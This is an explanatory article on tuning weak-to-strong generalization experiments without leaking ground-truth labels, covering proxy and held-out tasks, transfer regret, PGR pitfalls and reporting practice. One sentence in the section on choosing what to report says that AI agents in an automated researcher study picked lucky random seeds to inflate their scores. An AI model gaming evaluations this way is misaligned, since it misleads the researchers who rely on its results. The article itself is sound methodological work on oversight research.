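# Tuning weak-to-strong experiments on other tasks: which hyperparameters transfer, and what the protocol shows

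## What is a weak-to-strong experiment, and why is tuning it a problem?

In a weak-to-strong experiment, a more capable model learns a task from a less capable model's answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study a problem with human oversight of AI. Developers steer language models largely by training them on people's ratings of their output, which works as long as the raters can tell good output from bad. They often cannot when the output is a million lines of intricate code. Their labels will then contain errors, and a model trained on those labels may copy the errors or avoid them by drawing on what it already knows.

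This is hard to study directly because an experimenter who cannot check the answers cannot score the experiment. Weak-to-strong experiments therefore use a task whose correct answers the experimenter has. A small model stands in for the human, and a large model stands in for the system that the human can no longer check. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses the same substitution.

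Those correct answers are meant only for scoring the result. But the experimenter has them available, and it is normal in most of machine learning to use such labels to decide how to train as well. A weak-to-strong experiment run that way measures what weak supervision can achieve with the help of labels that nobody would have in the situation the experiment is meant to simulate.

### The setup and its measure

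The experimenter starts with a task whose correct labels, the ground truth, are known, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. Burns and colleagues split the training data of each such task in half. A small model, the *weak supervisor*, trains on the first half with ground truth. It then predicts the labels for the second half, and these predictions, errors included, are the *weak labels*. A large pretrained model, the *strong student*, trains on the second half with the weak labels. For comparison, a fresh copy of the large model trains on ground truth, and its score is the *strong ceiling*, a rough measure of the large model's full ability on the task. The experimenter tests all three models on the same test set and scores them against ground truth.

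The usual summary of the outcome is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has closed 10 of the 20 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.5. PGR is 0 if the student copies its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, and 1 if it does as well as it would have after training on the correct answers. Researchers often quote PGR as a percentage, and a "point" of PGR below means 0.01.

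The denominator magnifies small differences in accuracy. In the example, one extra point of accuracy is worth 5 points of PGR. If the supervisor had scored 78% instead of 60%, the same extra point would have been worth 50. A small accuracy gain from using the true labels can therefore look like a large gain in PGR. When EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, repeated the experiment with smaller public models, it set aside four datasets on which all three models were nearly perfect, because there was no gap left to recover.

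The 2023 experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on 22 natural language processing (NLP) classification datasets, on chess puzzles, and on the data used to train ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of two replies people will prefer. A GPT-4 student given plain training on labels from a supervisor at about GPT-2's level typically recovered around half of the gap on the NLP tasks. In reward modelling, the figure was usually closer to 10%.

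### Hyperparameters, and one loss that has several

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside the network. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that the experimenter chooses rather than one learned in training, such as the learning rate (how large each adjustment is), the number of epochs (passes through the data), or the weight of each term in the loss (the quantity that training reduces). Experimenters commonly choose hyperparameters by trying several values and comparing the results on a validation set (labelled examples kept out of training).

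A good example is the *confidence loss*, which Burns and colleagues added because a student that trains only to match weak labels may learn the supervisor's errors along with the task. The loss mixes the weak label with the student's own current opinion:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for the mismatch between a predicted probability and a target. The student assigns probability *f(x)* to the answer "yes" for input *x*, and *f_w(x)* is the weak label. The last term contains the student's *hardened* prediction, which is 1 if *f(x)* exceeds a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise.

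Minimising this loss is equivalent to training the student toward a single target that blends the supervisor's prediction with the student's own hardened prediction. The choice of α can therefore determine whether the student keeps an answer that differs from the supervisor's. Suppose the supervisor puts the probability of "yes" at 0.3, the student puts it at 0.8, and the threshold is 0.5. The student's prediction is above the threshold, so it hardens to 1. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so training makes the student less confident but doesn't change its answer from "yes". With α at 0.25, the target is 0.475, which is just below the threshold, so training moves the student toward the supervisor's "no".

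The loss has three such settings:

- The weight α, whose maximum was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.
- The warm-up. The weight rises in a straight line from 0 to its maximum over the first 20% of training, so the student's opinions count for little before it has learned much.
- The threshold *t*, which the method resets for each batch (the group of examples processed together) so that exactly half of the predictions lie above it.

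The threshold depends indirectly on the labels, because "half" is the right share only for datasets with about as many correct answers as incorrect ones. Burns and colleagues had balanced their datasets this way. For other tasks, they recommend estimating the share from the weak supervisor's predictions.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the NLP tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. Because the method's results depend so much on its settings, it matters how those settings are chosen.

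### Choosing the settings

Ground truth leaks into a result most obviously when experimenters search over hyperparameters and keep whichever values score best against the true labels. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked whether properties such as fairness and robustness pass from a weak model to a strong one. For robustness against deliberately altered inputs, they plotted accuracy across a range of values for each setting and chose the best, which were a maximum α of 0.1, a warm-up of 0.2 and six epochs. They split the data for this experiment into parts for training the supervisor, weak labelling and testing, with no separate validation set. Performance fell as α rose, so copying the 0.5 used in the original work would probably have led them to report a worse student.

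Such a search goes wrong in two ways. The first is luck. If six settings are equally good and each measured accuracy has a random error of about one point, the best-looking setting will on average appear roughly 1.3 points better than it is. In the example with the 60% supervisor and the 80% ceiling, that adds more than 6 points of PGR. A fresh set of test questions from the same task would remove this error, but not the second problem, which is that the experimenter chose the setting using labels that are supposed to be unavailable. The setting may really be the best for this task, and its measured score may be accurate, but nobody who lacked those labels, as the experiment assumes, could attain that score.

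Ground truth can also influence the student's settings indirectly. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study of students with several weak supervisors, notes that ground truth is unavailable in weak-to-strong training. In its text-generation experiments, the student therefore uses the settings of the strong-ceiling run, which were tuned on a validation set. The task's true labels still affect the result, but this is a milder leak than a direct search, and it may even work against the student, since settings that suit clean labels need not suit faulty ones.

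The clearest evidence of how much model selection can matter comes from weakly supervised learning, a neighbouring field in which the faulty labels come from keyword rules and similar sources. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested five established methods on eight language datasets and varied only the labels used for model selection, which included choosing when to stop training. With selection on clean labels, every method beat the weak labels it had learned from. With selection on weak labels, the methods barely beat them and did no better than models with randomly drawn settings. This shows that an entire literature's gains can come from its validation sets. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) still describes clean validation labels as the field's usual guide for hyperparameter search, and uses them for early stopping. The result may not fully apply to weak-to-strong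 experiments, since the students of Burns and colleagues outperformed their supervisors without clean labels for stopping.

### Choosing the checkpoint

During training, an experimenter can save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later keep the best one. Early stopping means making this choice while training is still running. It matters most when labels contain errors. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that neural networks can fit even random labels, but only after many rounds of training, so stopping at the right time can leave a model that has learned the pattern but not the mistakes.

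Burns and colleagues saw this happen when the gap between supervisor and student was large. The student's true accuracy often rose at first, then began to drop well before the student had gone through the data once. The researchers measured how much an experimenter would gain by stopping when accuracy on the true test labels was highest, and their 2023 figures follow.

| Task and training method | Stopping on ground truth, compared with | Gain in PGR |
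|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling, plain training | the end of training | about 5 points |
| NLP tasks, plain training | the end of training | about 15 points |
| NLP tasks, plain training | stopping on weak labels | about 10 points |
| NLP tasks, plain training, large gaps only | stopping on weak labels | about 15 points |
| NLP tasks, confidence loss, large gaps only | stopping on weak labels | about 5 points |

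The 5-point gain in reward modelling is sizeable relative to plain training, which recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that every figure is partly luck, because picking the best of many noisy test scores slightly overstates the model's performance. They call the procedure cheating and do not count it as a valid method. In their NLP experiments they stopped training based on accuracy against weak labels, and for chess and reward modelling they did not stop early.

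The last two rows of the table show that stopping on ground truth helps plain training much more than it helps the confidence loss, which already limits the copying of errors. Using it for both would therefore shrink the measured advantage of the confidence loss by about 10 points where the gap is large. So a leak can distort the comparison between two methods even when both benefit from it.

All of these sizes can change with the setup. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a mathematical model of weak-to-strong training and finds that the outcome depends on the amount of data. With abundant data, the student early in training fits the correctly labelled examples but not the incorrect labels, which is the desired result. In the paper's simulations, further training often lowered the student's accuracy to the supervisor's level or below. With limited data, the student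 could surpass its supervisor without early stopping. The checkpoint leak should therefore be largest where weak labels are plentiful and the student trains long enough to learn their errors.

### Choosing what to report

A researcher who tunes nothing on the true labels still uses them if they try ten methods, score each against ground truth, and report the best. Burns and colleagues say they scored their methods this way many times during development, although they kept their largest model and about half of the NLP tasks out of the process. They selected the confidence loss this way. Around ten other ideas, including stronger regularisation, averaging model weights, and training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about, gave little or no consistent benefit, though the researchers say they did not tune each of these optimally.

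Choosing among methods is easily confused with choosing among settings. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) compares several losses. For the confidence loss, it tries six combinations of two maximum weights and three warm-up lengths. It tries four configurations of one rival loss and five of another. The main comparison uses the best result for each of these three losses, again without a separate validation set. The baseline, plain cross-entropy, has none of these extra settings to choose from, so some of the gap between it and the other losses may come from the number of settings tried.

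Automation makes the problem worse because a program can make far more attempts than a person. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, AI agents with unlimited access to test scores even picked random seeds that happened to score well.

### Doing without the labels, or finding them elsewhere

Researchers can choose settings without ground truth for the whole task in several ways. One is to keep the settings whose student agrees best with weak labels on held-out examples, as EleutherAI did when deciding when to stop training its students, but this also rewards a student for reproducing the supervisor's errors. Another is to use signals such as the confidence or consistency of the model's answers. For example, *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines a rule for ordinary fine-tuning that uses held-out prompts without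 labels and selects a checkpoint by how well its answers agree with those of the other checkpoints. A third is to obtain a small set of trusted labels for the task itself. Zhu and colleagues found that about 30 examples per class were enough for choosing settings, but on most datasets it was better to train on the trusted examples directly once there were more than ten per class.

Tuning on other tasks uses true labels from *proxy tasks*, where the experimenter is allowed to use ground truth. The experimenter runs the full weak-to-strong experiment on these tasks and searches, as freely as the computing budget allows, for the learning rate, α or stopping rule that produces the best students. The experimenter then freezes these choices and applies them to *held-out tasks*, whose ground truth is used only once, to compute the score. The search uses no true labels from the held-out tasks, but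 it can still reward a student for being right where its supervisor is wrong, which agreement with weak labels cannot do.

Unlike the other approaches, this one assumes that what works on the proxy tasks also works on the held-out ones. If the best α for judging science answers is a poor α for judging code, the frozen value will lower performance on code, and the score will reflect that loss. This is an advantage for an experimenter who wants to know what is achievable without the labels. Fixing hyperparameters in this way also has a precedent in semi-supervised learning, where models learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Zhu and colleagues recount that, after the field was criticised for its oversized validation sets, recent work dropped them and used one fixed set of hyperparameters across datasets.

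## How does tuning on proxy tasks and testing on held-out tasks work, step by step?

Tuning on proxy tasks works only if every setting is fixed before anyone sees a held-out result, because adjusting a setting afterward uses the held-out task's labels.

### The procedure

1. Split the tasks. The experimenter assigns each task to the proxy group or the held-out group before training any student.
2. Fix the search. They list the settings to try (the search grid), the number of random seeds for each, the score to compare, and the rule for choosing a winner, including how to break ties.
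3. Run every setting on every proxy. For each proxy task they train a weak supervisor, collect its weak labels, train a student with every setting in the grid, and score each student against ground truth.
4. Aggregate. For each setting, they combine its scores on the proxies into one number.
5. Freeze. They record the setting with the best number and stop tuning.
6. Run once on the held-out tasks. They train a student on each held-out task's weak labels with the frozen setting.
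7. Score. They compare these students with ground truth and report the results, good or bad.

The single run in step 6 can include several random seeds, as long as the experimenter reports the average score and not the best one. An experimenter who dislikes the scores in step 7 can widen the grid and search again, but the held-out tasks then become proxy tasks, and the next result needs new held-out tasks.

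Step 3 takes most of the compute. Testing four learning rates and three values of α on eight proxies, with three seeds each, takes 288 student runs. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to limit the number of runs in reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and reward. The procedure tries every setting in every environment (the equivalent of a task) with only a few runs each, averages the results across environments, selects one setting, and evaluates it with many new runs. The new runs are needed because the best score in a noisy sweep is partly due to luck. In 10,000 simulated experiments with three runs per setting in the sweep, the procedure ranked four algorithms correctly every time. But the paper selects and evaluates settings on the same six environments, so this result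 shows that the selection is consistent, but not whether the chosen setting would work well in a new environment.

### Choosing one setting from many scores

Step 4 needs a formula. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, computed better default settings for six standard learning algorithms from experiments on 38 datasets, and their definition of a default fits here. Let $s_t(\theta)$ be the score on proxy task *t* of a student trained with setting θ, and let there be *T* proxies and a grid Θ. The frozen setting is

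$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta \in \Theta}\; g\big(s_1(\theta), \dots, s_T(\theta)\big)$$

where *g* is a summary function. Probst and colleagues suggest the mean or the median, and the worst case is a third option:

$$g_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t(\theta), \qquad g_{\text{median}} = \operatorname*{median}_{t}\, s_t(\theta), \qquad g_{\text{worst}} = \min_{t}\, s_t(\theta)$$

In an invented example, the only setting to tune is α, the weight on the student's own predictions in the confidence loss. The experimenter tries three values of α on proxy tasks A, B and C and measures each student's PGR.

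| α | A | B | C | Mean | Median | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .30 | .40 | .20 | .30 | .30 | .20 |
| 0.5 | .50 | .45 | .40 | .45 | .45 | .40 |
| 0.75 | .80 | .60 | .10 | .50 | .60 | .10 |

The mean is highest at 0.75, because the gains on A and B outweigh the collapse on C. The median is also highest at 0.75, and would be no matter how badly the student did on C. The worst case is highest at 0.5.

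Collapses like the one on C happen in practice. When Patterson and colleagues looked for the best single setting for the DeepQ algorithm, the setting with the best average performance did worse than random action in two of the six environments. DeepQ had looked reliable when they tuned it for each environment separately. They also tried worst-case selection and reached very similar conclusions about the algorithms, with slightly less variation between simulated experiments.

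The mean makes sense if the experimenter regards the held-out tasks as further draws from the same population as the proxies, and if a gain on one task makes up for a loss on another. The worst case makes more sense if one failure would do more harm than several successes would do good. However, it lets a single proxy decide the outcome, and that proxy may be unusual or its score may be noisy. Either way, the rule belongs in step 2, because an experimenter who leaves it open could score the winners of all three rules on the held-out tasks and publish the most flattering result.

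### Transfer regret

The frozen setting will rarely be the best one for a held-out task. *Transfer regret* is the cost of that mismatch. On held-out task *h* it is

$$R_h = \max_{\theta \in \Theta} s_h(\theta) - s_h(\theta^*)$$

The first term is the score under oracle tuning, where the experimenter chooses the setting with the held-out task's own ground truth.

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60% on held-out task D and the ceiling model scores 80%. Students trained with α at 0, 0.5 and 0.75 score 66%, 70% and 68%, so their PGRs are .30, .50 and .40. The experimenter who selected α by the mean froze 0.75 and reports a PGR of .40, with a regret of .10. The experimenter who selected α by the worst case froze 0.5 and reports a PGR of .50, with a regret of 0. The first experimenter's student leaves .60 of the gap unrecovered. The best α in the grid would have recovered .10 of that and left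 the other .50.

Measuring regret means running the whole grid on the held-out task, so the experimenter should do it only after recording the frozen score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, ask researchers to label oracle results as such and to limit access to the test domain. Their field, domain generalization, trains models on some kinds of data, such as photographs, and tests them on others, such as cartoons. In their experiments, they limited the oracle search to 20 settings per algorithm, with no choice among checkpoints. The limit should be stated because a longer search finds a better oracle setting, which increases regret. Luck in picking the oracle setting also inflates regret. The experimenter can remove that error by choosing the oracle setting on half of the test examples and comparing it with the frozen setting on the other half.

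Regret matters most in comparisons between methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared plain training with invariant risk minimization on Colored MNIST, a dataset of tinted handwritten digits. When they tuned both on the test domain, invariant risk minimization scored 70.2% and plain training 58.5%. When they tuned on validation examples from the training domains, the scores were 51.8% and 52.0%. Regret was therefore 18.4 points for invariant risk minimization and 6.5 for plain training, and this difference accounts for the whole apparent lead of invariant risk minimization. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the same subtraction, oracle score minus ordinary score, to measure possible leakage. It recommends testing on several domains at once, because one hyperparameter setting can fit a single test domain more easily than several.

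Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define a measure similar to average regret, which they call hyperparameter sensitivity. It is the average score with settings tuned for each environment minus the average score of the best fixed setting. In over 4.3 million runs of PPO, a widely used algorithm, they found that the normalisation techniques that raised its tuned performance also raised its sensitivity. The gains from those techniques therefore depend partly on tuning for each environment, which a comparison of tuned scores alone would not show.

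### Why averaging PGR is risky

The worked example averages PGRs, which is safe only when every task has a wide gap between supervisor and ceiling. If the supervisor scores 94%, the student 95% and the ceiling model 96%, a one-point error in the student's score moves the PGR from .5 to 0 or 1. Errors of that size are ordinary, since a score of 95% on a 500-question test has a standard error of about one point.

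Errors in the other two scores matter as well. If *P* is the PGR, *w* and *c* are the scores of the supervisor and the ceiling model, and the three measurements have independent standard errors $\sigma_s$ (student), $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_c$, then approximately

$$\text{SE}(P) \approx \frac{1}{c-w}\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + (1-P)^2\,\sigma_w^2 + P^2\,\sigma_c^2}$$

If each of the three models' scores has a standard error of one point and the PGR is .5, the standard error of the PGR is about .06 when the gap between the weak model and the strong ceiling is 20 points, and about .61 when the gap is 2 points. Scoring all three models on the same questions usually reduces this error, because some of the errors in their scores then cancel.

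When the gap is narrow, the weak model can even beat the strong ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in those cases and leaves the entries blank. The gap can also be narrow because a task is too hard. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the strong ceilings in that paper are between 7.4% and 12.6%, so the PGR there depends on a few points of accuracy.

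Averaging PGR across tasks lets one task with a small gap between supervisor and ceiling scores determine which α is chosen. Those two scores are the same for every α, so choosing α by mean PGR is the same as choosing it by a weighted average of student accuracies, where each task's weight is one divided by its gap. A task with a 2-point gap therefore counts ten times as much as one with a 20-point gap.

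Suppose A, B and C each have a 20-point gap, and we add a fourth proxy, E, with the 2-point gap above. Every student's true accuracy on E is 95%, but the student with α = 0.5 gets lucky and measures 96%. Its PGR on E is 1, while the student with α = 0.75 has a PGR of 0.5. The mean PGR over the four proxies is now 0.59 for α = 0.5 and 0.50 for α = 0.75, so one lucky point on the least informative task has changed the frozen setting.

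One remedy is to pool the gaps before dividing:

$$\text{PGR}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - w_t)}{\sum_t (c_t - w_t)}$$

In the example with E, α at 0.75 recovers 31 of 62 points and α at 0.5 recovers 29, so 0.75 still ranks higher. Because the denominator is the same for every setting, pooled PGR always ranks settings in the same order as plain average accuracy. An experimenter can therefore tune on accuracy and use pooled PGR only to describe the outcome. But tasks with wide gaps tend to dominate the choice, because accuracy on them has more room to differ between settings.

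Another remedy is to exclude saturated tasks, as EleutherAI did, by a rule fixed in advance. For example, the rule might drop any task on which the ceiling is less than five points above the supervisor. It can use these two scores because they are available before any student is trained, but it must not depend on the students' performance. The paper can still report raw accuracies for excluded held-out tasks. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) takes a similar approach in interpretability research, using a ratio of the same form as PGR to measure how much of the information available in a model's input a simple classifier can recover from the model's internal activations. Where the estimated floor is too far below chance for the ratio to make sense, Garg reports the raw score.

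Ranks avoid the problem of scale. Patterson and colleagues replace each score with the share of all recorded runs in the same environment that it beats. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) provide supporting evidence from a related problem, forecasting the final accuracy of training runs. In *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, they found that order carried over between image datasets much better than absolute accuracy did. However, ranks discard the size of differences, so a setting that wins by a tenth of a point on three tasks and loses by ten points on a fourth can come out ahead. Adkins and colleagues keep more of that information by rescaling each environment so that its 5th and 95th percentile scores become 0 and 1.

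### Freezing a value or freezing a rule

An experimenter can freeze either a value, such as α = 0.5, or a rule that computes the setting separately for each task. The rule can use only information that would be available without ground truth, such as the weak labels, the unlabelled inputs, or the student's predictions or size.

Burns and colleagues used rules of this kind when they applied weak-label stopping on the NLP tasks and chose a maximum α by student size. Rules usually contain constants, such as how long to wait for an improvement before stopping, and the experimenter tunes these on the proxy tasks too.

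Unlike a fixed value, a rule can adapt to the task, but it isn't always better. The standard software for support vector machines, a classical type of classifier, sets one parameter to 1 divided by the number of input variables. Probst and colleagues replaced this rule with a constant and tuned the other defaults at the same time. On datasets not used to choose them, the new defaults did slightly better, by .008 on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They still think that rules based on a dataset's characteristics could improve considerably on their constants.

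A rule for choosing hyperparameters is legitimate if someone with the inputs, the weak labels and the two models, but no true labels for the task, could compute the same setting. Fixing the rule in advance is not enough. For example, "Try three values on the new task and keep the most accurate" is a fixed rule, but it is oracle tuning because measuring accuracy requires true labels. A subtler case is the share of "yes" answers used to set the threshold in the confidence loss. This share can be estimated from the weak labels without leaking ground truth, but not counted from the true labels.

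### What counts as held out

"Held out" can mean several things, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Held out | Example | What the score then tests |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Tune α on some science questions, score on others | Whether α won by luck on the tuning questions |
| Tasks | Tune on one ethics dataset, score on another | Whether α suits a new dataset of a familiar kind |
| Domains | Tune on ethics, score on chess | Whether α suits a new kind of problem |
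| Model sizes | Tune on small students, score on a larger one | Whether α suits a more capable student |

Holding out examples within each task is necessary but not sufficient, and the split needs some care. Burns and colleagues kept examples that shared a question or a premise in the same half of the data, so that the supervisor never trained on an example closely related to one it later labelled.

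The line between a new task and a new domain is a matter of judgement. Four of the 22 NLP datasets that Burns and colleagues used come from one collection, ETHICS, and cover justice, deontology, virtue and utilitarianism. A random split would probably put some of them among the proxies and others among the held-out tasks. The experiment would then test transfer to new datasets but show little about transfer to new domains. An experimenter who wants to test transfer between domains should keep each family of datasets together, either among the proxies or among the held-out tasks.

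The same choice arises in tuning. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compares selecting models on validation examples pooled from all the training domains with reserving one whole domain for selection. Pooling needs no extra domain, but the paper considers it unclear whether results on pooled examples predict performance in other domains. In the experiments of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, pooling still did better than leaving out one domain at a time, with plain training averaging 67.0% over seven datasets compared with 63.8%. Most of the difference came from Colored MNIST, where the relation between image and label changes with the domain. When there are few domains, holding out one that is unlike the rest can lead to a poor selection.

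These results apply only loosely to weak-to-strong experiments. In domain generalization, the trained model must work on a kind of data it has never seen. A weak-to-strong student does train on the held-out task, using weak labels, and only its hyperparameters come from the proxy tasks.

An experimenter can also hold out tasks and model sizes together, as Burns and colleagues did in part. If the frozen setting then fails, either the new tasks or the new size could be the cause. To separate the two, the experimenter can also score the setting on the new tasks at the old size and on the old tasks at the new size.

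### What ground truth may still do on a held-out task

The true labels of a held-out task should be used only to train the weak supervisor, train the ceiling model and score the student. The supervisor and the ceiling model have their own hyperparameters, which affect the PGR even though they aren't used to train the student.

The experimenter can tune the weak supervisor like an ordinary model, on validation examples from the supervisor's half of the data, and should fix it before training a student. Choosing among supervisors by how well their students do would be oracle tuning. A badly tuned supervisor can also make the student's improvement look larger, because it lowers the starting point and may make errors that are easier to avoid. In a simplified setting, Burns and colleagues found that students did much better than their training labels when the errors were random, but improved very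 little on a supervisor they could reproduce exactly.

The ceiling model needs at least as thorough a hyperparameter search as the student, using ground truth and separate validation examples. Garg points out that underestimating the ceiling inflates the normalised score, and the same is true of PGR. On task D, the student at 68% has a PGR of .40 when the ceiling is 80%. If a poorly tuned ceiling model reached only 76%, the same student would have a PGR of .50. That gain of .10 is as large as the whole regret from choosing the wrong α. The ceiling's tuned settings should not then be reused for the student, although the text-generation study by Cui, Zhang and colleagues did this.

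A technique that improves a model whatever labels it learns from should also be applied to the ceiling model. Burns and colleagues tested an extra round of training on the text of the reward-modelling data, without the preference labels. This helped both students and ceiling models, so they compared the students with ceiling models that had also received the extra training. PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 points.

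### Rotating the held-out task

With only a few tasks, a single split wastes data and makes the result depend on which tasks happened to land on which side. In leave-one-task-out rotation, the experimenter holds out each task in turn, selects a setting on all the others, and scores it on the one left out. With tasks A to D from the example, and the PGRs already given, the rotation produces these results:

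| Held-out task | α chosen by mean | PGR | Regret | α chosen by worst case | PGR | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | .50 | .30 | 0.5 | .50 | .30 |
| B | 0.5 | .45 | .15 | 0.5 | .45 | .15 |
| C | 0.75 | .10 | .30 | 0.5 | .40 | 0 |
| D | 0.75 | .40 | .10 | 0.5 | .50 | 0 |
| Average | | .36 | .21 | | .46 | .11 |

Without rotation, an experimenter might choose α by its mean PGR over all four tasks and measure regret on the same four. They would pick 0.75 and find an average regret of .10, less than half the .21 found with rotation, because each task's results would have influenced the setting tested on it. Probst and colleagues found the same effect in real data when they repeatedly chose defaults on 90% of their datasets and tested them on the rest. Average regret rose from .024 to .037 for elastic net, a type of linear model, but stayed at .006 for k-nearest neighbours, which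 has one setting to tune.

In weak-to-strong experiments, each student trains on a single task. Once every setting has run on every task, rotating the held-out task requires no more training, only arithmetic on the table of scores. In domain generalization, a model trains on several domains together, so leaving out a different one means training again.

The average over a rotation describes the tuning procedure rather than any one value of α, since different rounds may freeze different values. The rounds also share most of their proxies, so their results are not independent, which affects how many tasks an experimenter needs. Because every task serves as a proxy in some round, the experimenter sees all the scores and may be tempted to adjust the grid or the rule. Keeping a few tasks out of the rotation guards against this. Naik and colleagues set aside a fifth of their hyperparameter configurations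 throughout development and computed every headline result on those.

Luck in the hyperparameter search is a separate source of error. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their entire study three times, with new randomly chosen hyperparameters, starting weights and data splits each time, and based their error bars on the variation between repetitions. If they had repeated only the final training run, the error bars would not have accounted for the possibility that one method did better because its search happened to find good hyperparameters.

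### What a paper should report

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalization method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings. By the same standard, a paper on weak-to-strong training that tunes on proxy tasks should report:

- the proxy and held-out tasks, how the researchers divided them, and any related datasets that ended up on opposite sides;
- the model sizes at which they tuned and those at which they scored;
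- the full grid, the number of seeds, the selection rule, and when they fixed each of these;
- the frozen values, and for every frozen rule, what information it reads;
- the raw scores of supervisor, student and ceiling on each held-out task, next to the PGR;
- the rule for excluding tasks, and the tasks it excluded;
- how they tuned the supervisor and the ceiling model;
- the number of settings they tried for each method, including the baseline;
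- the transfer regret on each held-out task, with the size of the oracle's search;
- how many times anyone scored a student against held-out ground truth, including during development.

Practices can differ even within one paper. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same settings for every dataset in its first two experiments. In the third, it tunes the settings for each dataset and reports the best result. The paper states this difference, so readers can treat the third result as oracle tuning. The paper also reports how the results change with the settings, and the correlation in the third experiment stayed at around 0.6 with the worst settings tried.

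## Who has tuned weak-to-strong experiments this way?

The clearest example among weak-to-strong papers is the one that introduced the method, by Burns and colleagues. They tuned on eight of their 22 NLP datasets and kept their largest model out of the search. Researchers in other parts of machine learning had already tuned this way.

### Precedents in video games and few-shot learning

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, proposed the procedure for programs that play Atari 2600 video games. They tuned their learning agents on five games, adjusting settings such as the learning rate and how often the agent tries a random move, and then tested the agents on 50 other games. They drew the 50 at random from 123 games that suited the software and the experiment, out of 381 listed on Wikipedia. They wrote that researchers should ideally evaluate an agent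 on the test games only once and not modify it afterward.

One of their five methods, DISCO, which tries to detect the objects on the screen, did much worse on the new games. It scored 76% as much as the best method on Asterix and 63% on Seaquest, both tuning games. On Zaxxon, a test game, it scored 70 points and the best method scored 3,365. Someone who saw only the tuning games would have thought DISCO was only somewhat worse than the others. The paper reports that learning agents beat simple baselines in 40 of 55 games, but that count includes the five tuning games. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) later found, in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, that people using the platform had come to evaluate agents in diverse ways.

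Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, applied the idea to language models that learn a task from a few dozen labelled examples. That leaves hardly any examples for validation, so they wanted a single recipe, T-Few, that would work on any new task without adjustment. They designed it on a model with 3 billion parameters, comparing losses and training methods by their median accuracy on nine datasets. They added two terms to the usual loss and summed all three without weights, because weights would have been more hyperparameters to tune.

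Liu and colleagues then used the same hyperparameters, including 1,000 training steps and a learning rate of 0.003, on an 11-billion-parameter model. It reached 72.4% on the nine design datasets, where only the model size was new. They also ran a harder test on RAFT, a benchmark of 11 practical text classification tasks. Each task has 50 training examples, no validation set and a test set whose labels are not public, so the researchers could not tune on those labels. T-Few scored 75.8%, compared with 73.5% for the human baseline and 69.6% for the next-best method.

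Neither precedent involves a weak supervisor. The Atari agents learned from the real game score, and T-Few learned from correct labels. Both are evidence that settings can carry over when the training signal is correct. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the settings must also suit the supervisor's errors, which can change from task to task.

### The tuning design of the 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues give two different descriptions of what they held out. In an appendix on the NLP experiments, they say they tuned their methods' hyperparameters only on smaller models and on eight datasets, which leaves 14 of the 22 datasets (64%) outside the tuning. In a footnote in the main text, they say they held out GPT-4 and "about half" of the NLP tasks throughout the project, and admit that they scored students against ground truth many times while developing their methods.

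Both statements could be true. The team may have tuned on eight datasets and looked at scores on about three more while deciding which methods to pursue, although the paper doesn't say so. A task whose scores influenced the choice of method is not held out, even if nobody used it to tune a learning rate, so the footnote's count of about 11 tasks is safer.

Burns and colleagues also used *linear probes* as a proxy for fine-tuning, since they take less compute. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole model, whereas a linear probe leaves the model unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on its internal activations. They found probes useful for trying out methods quickly, because the broad trends matched those of fine-tuning. The confidence loss first looked promising in the probe experiments.

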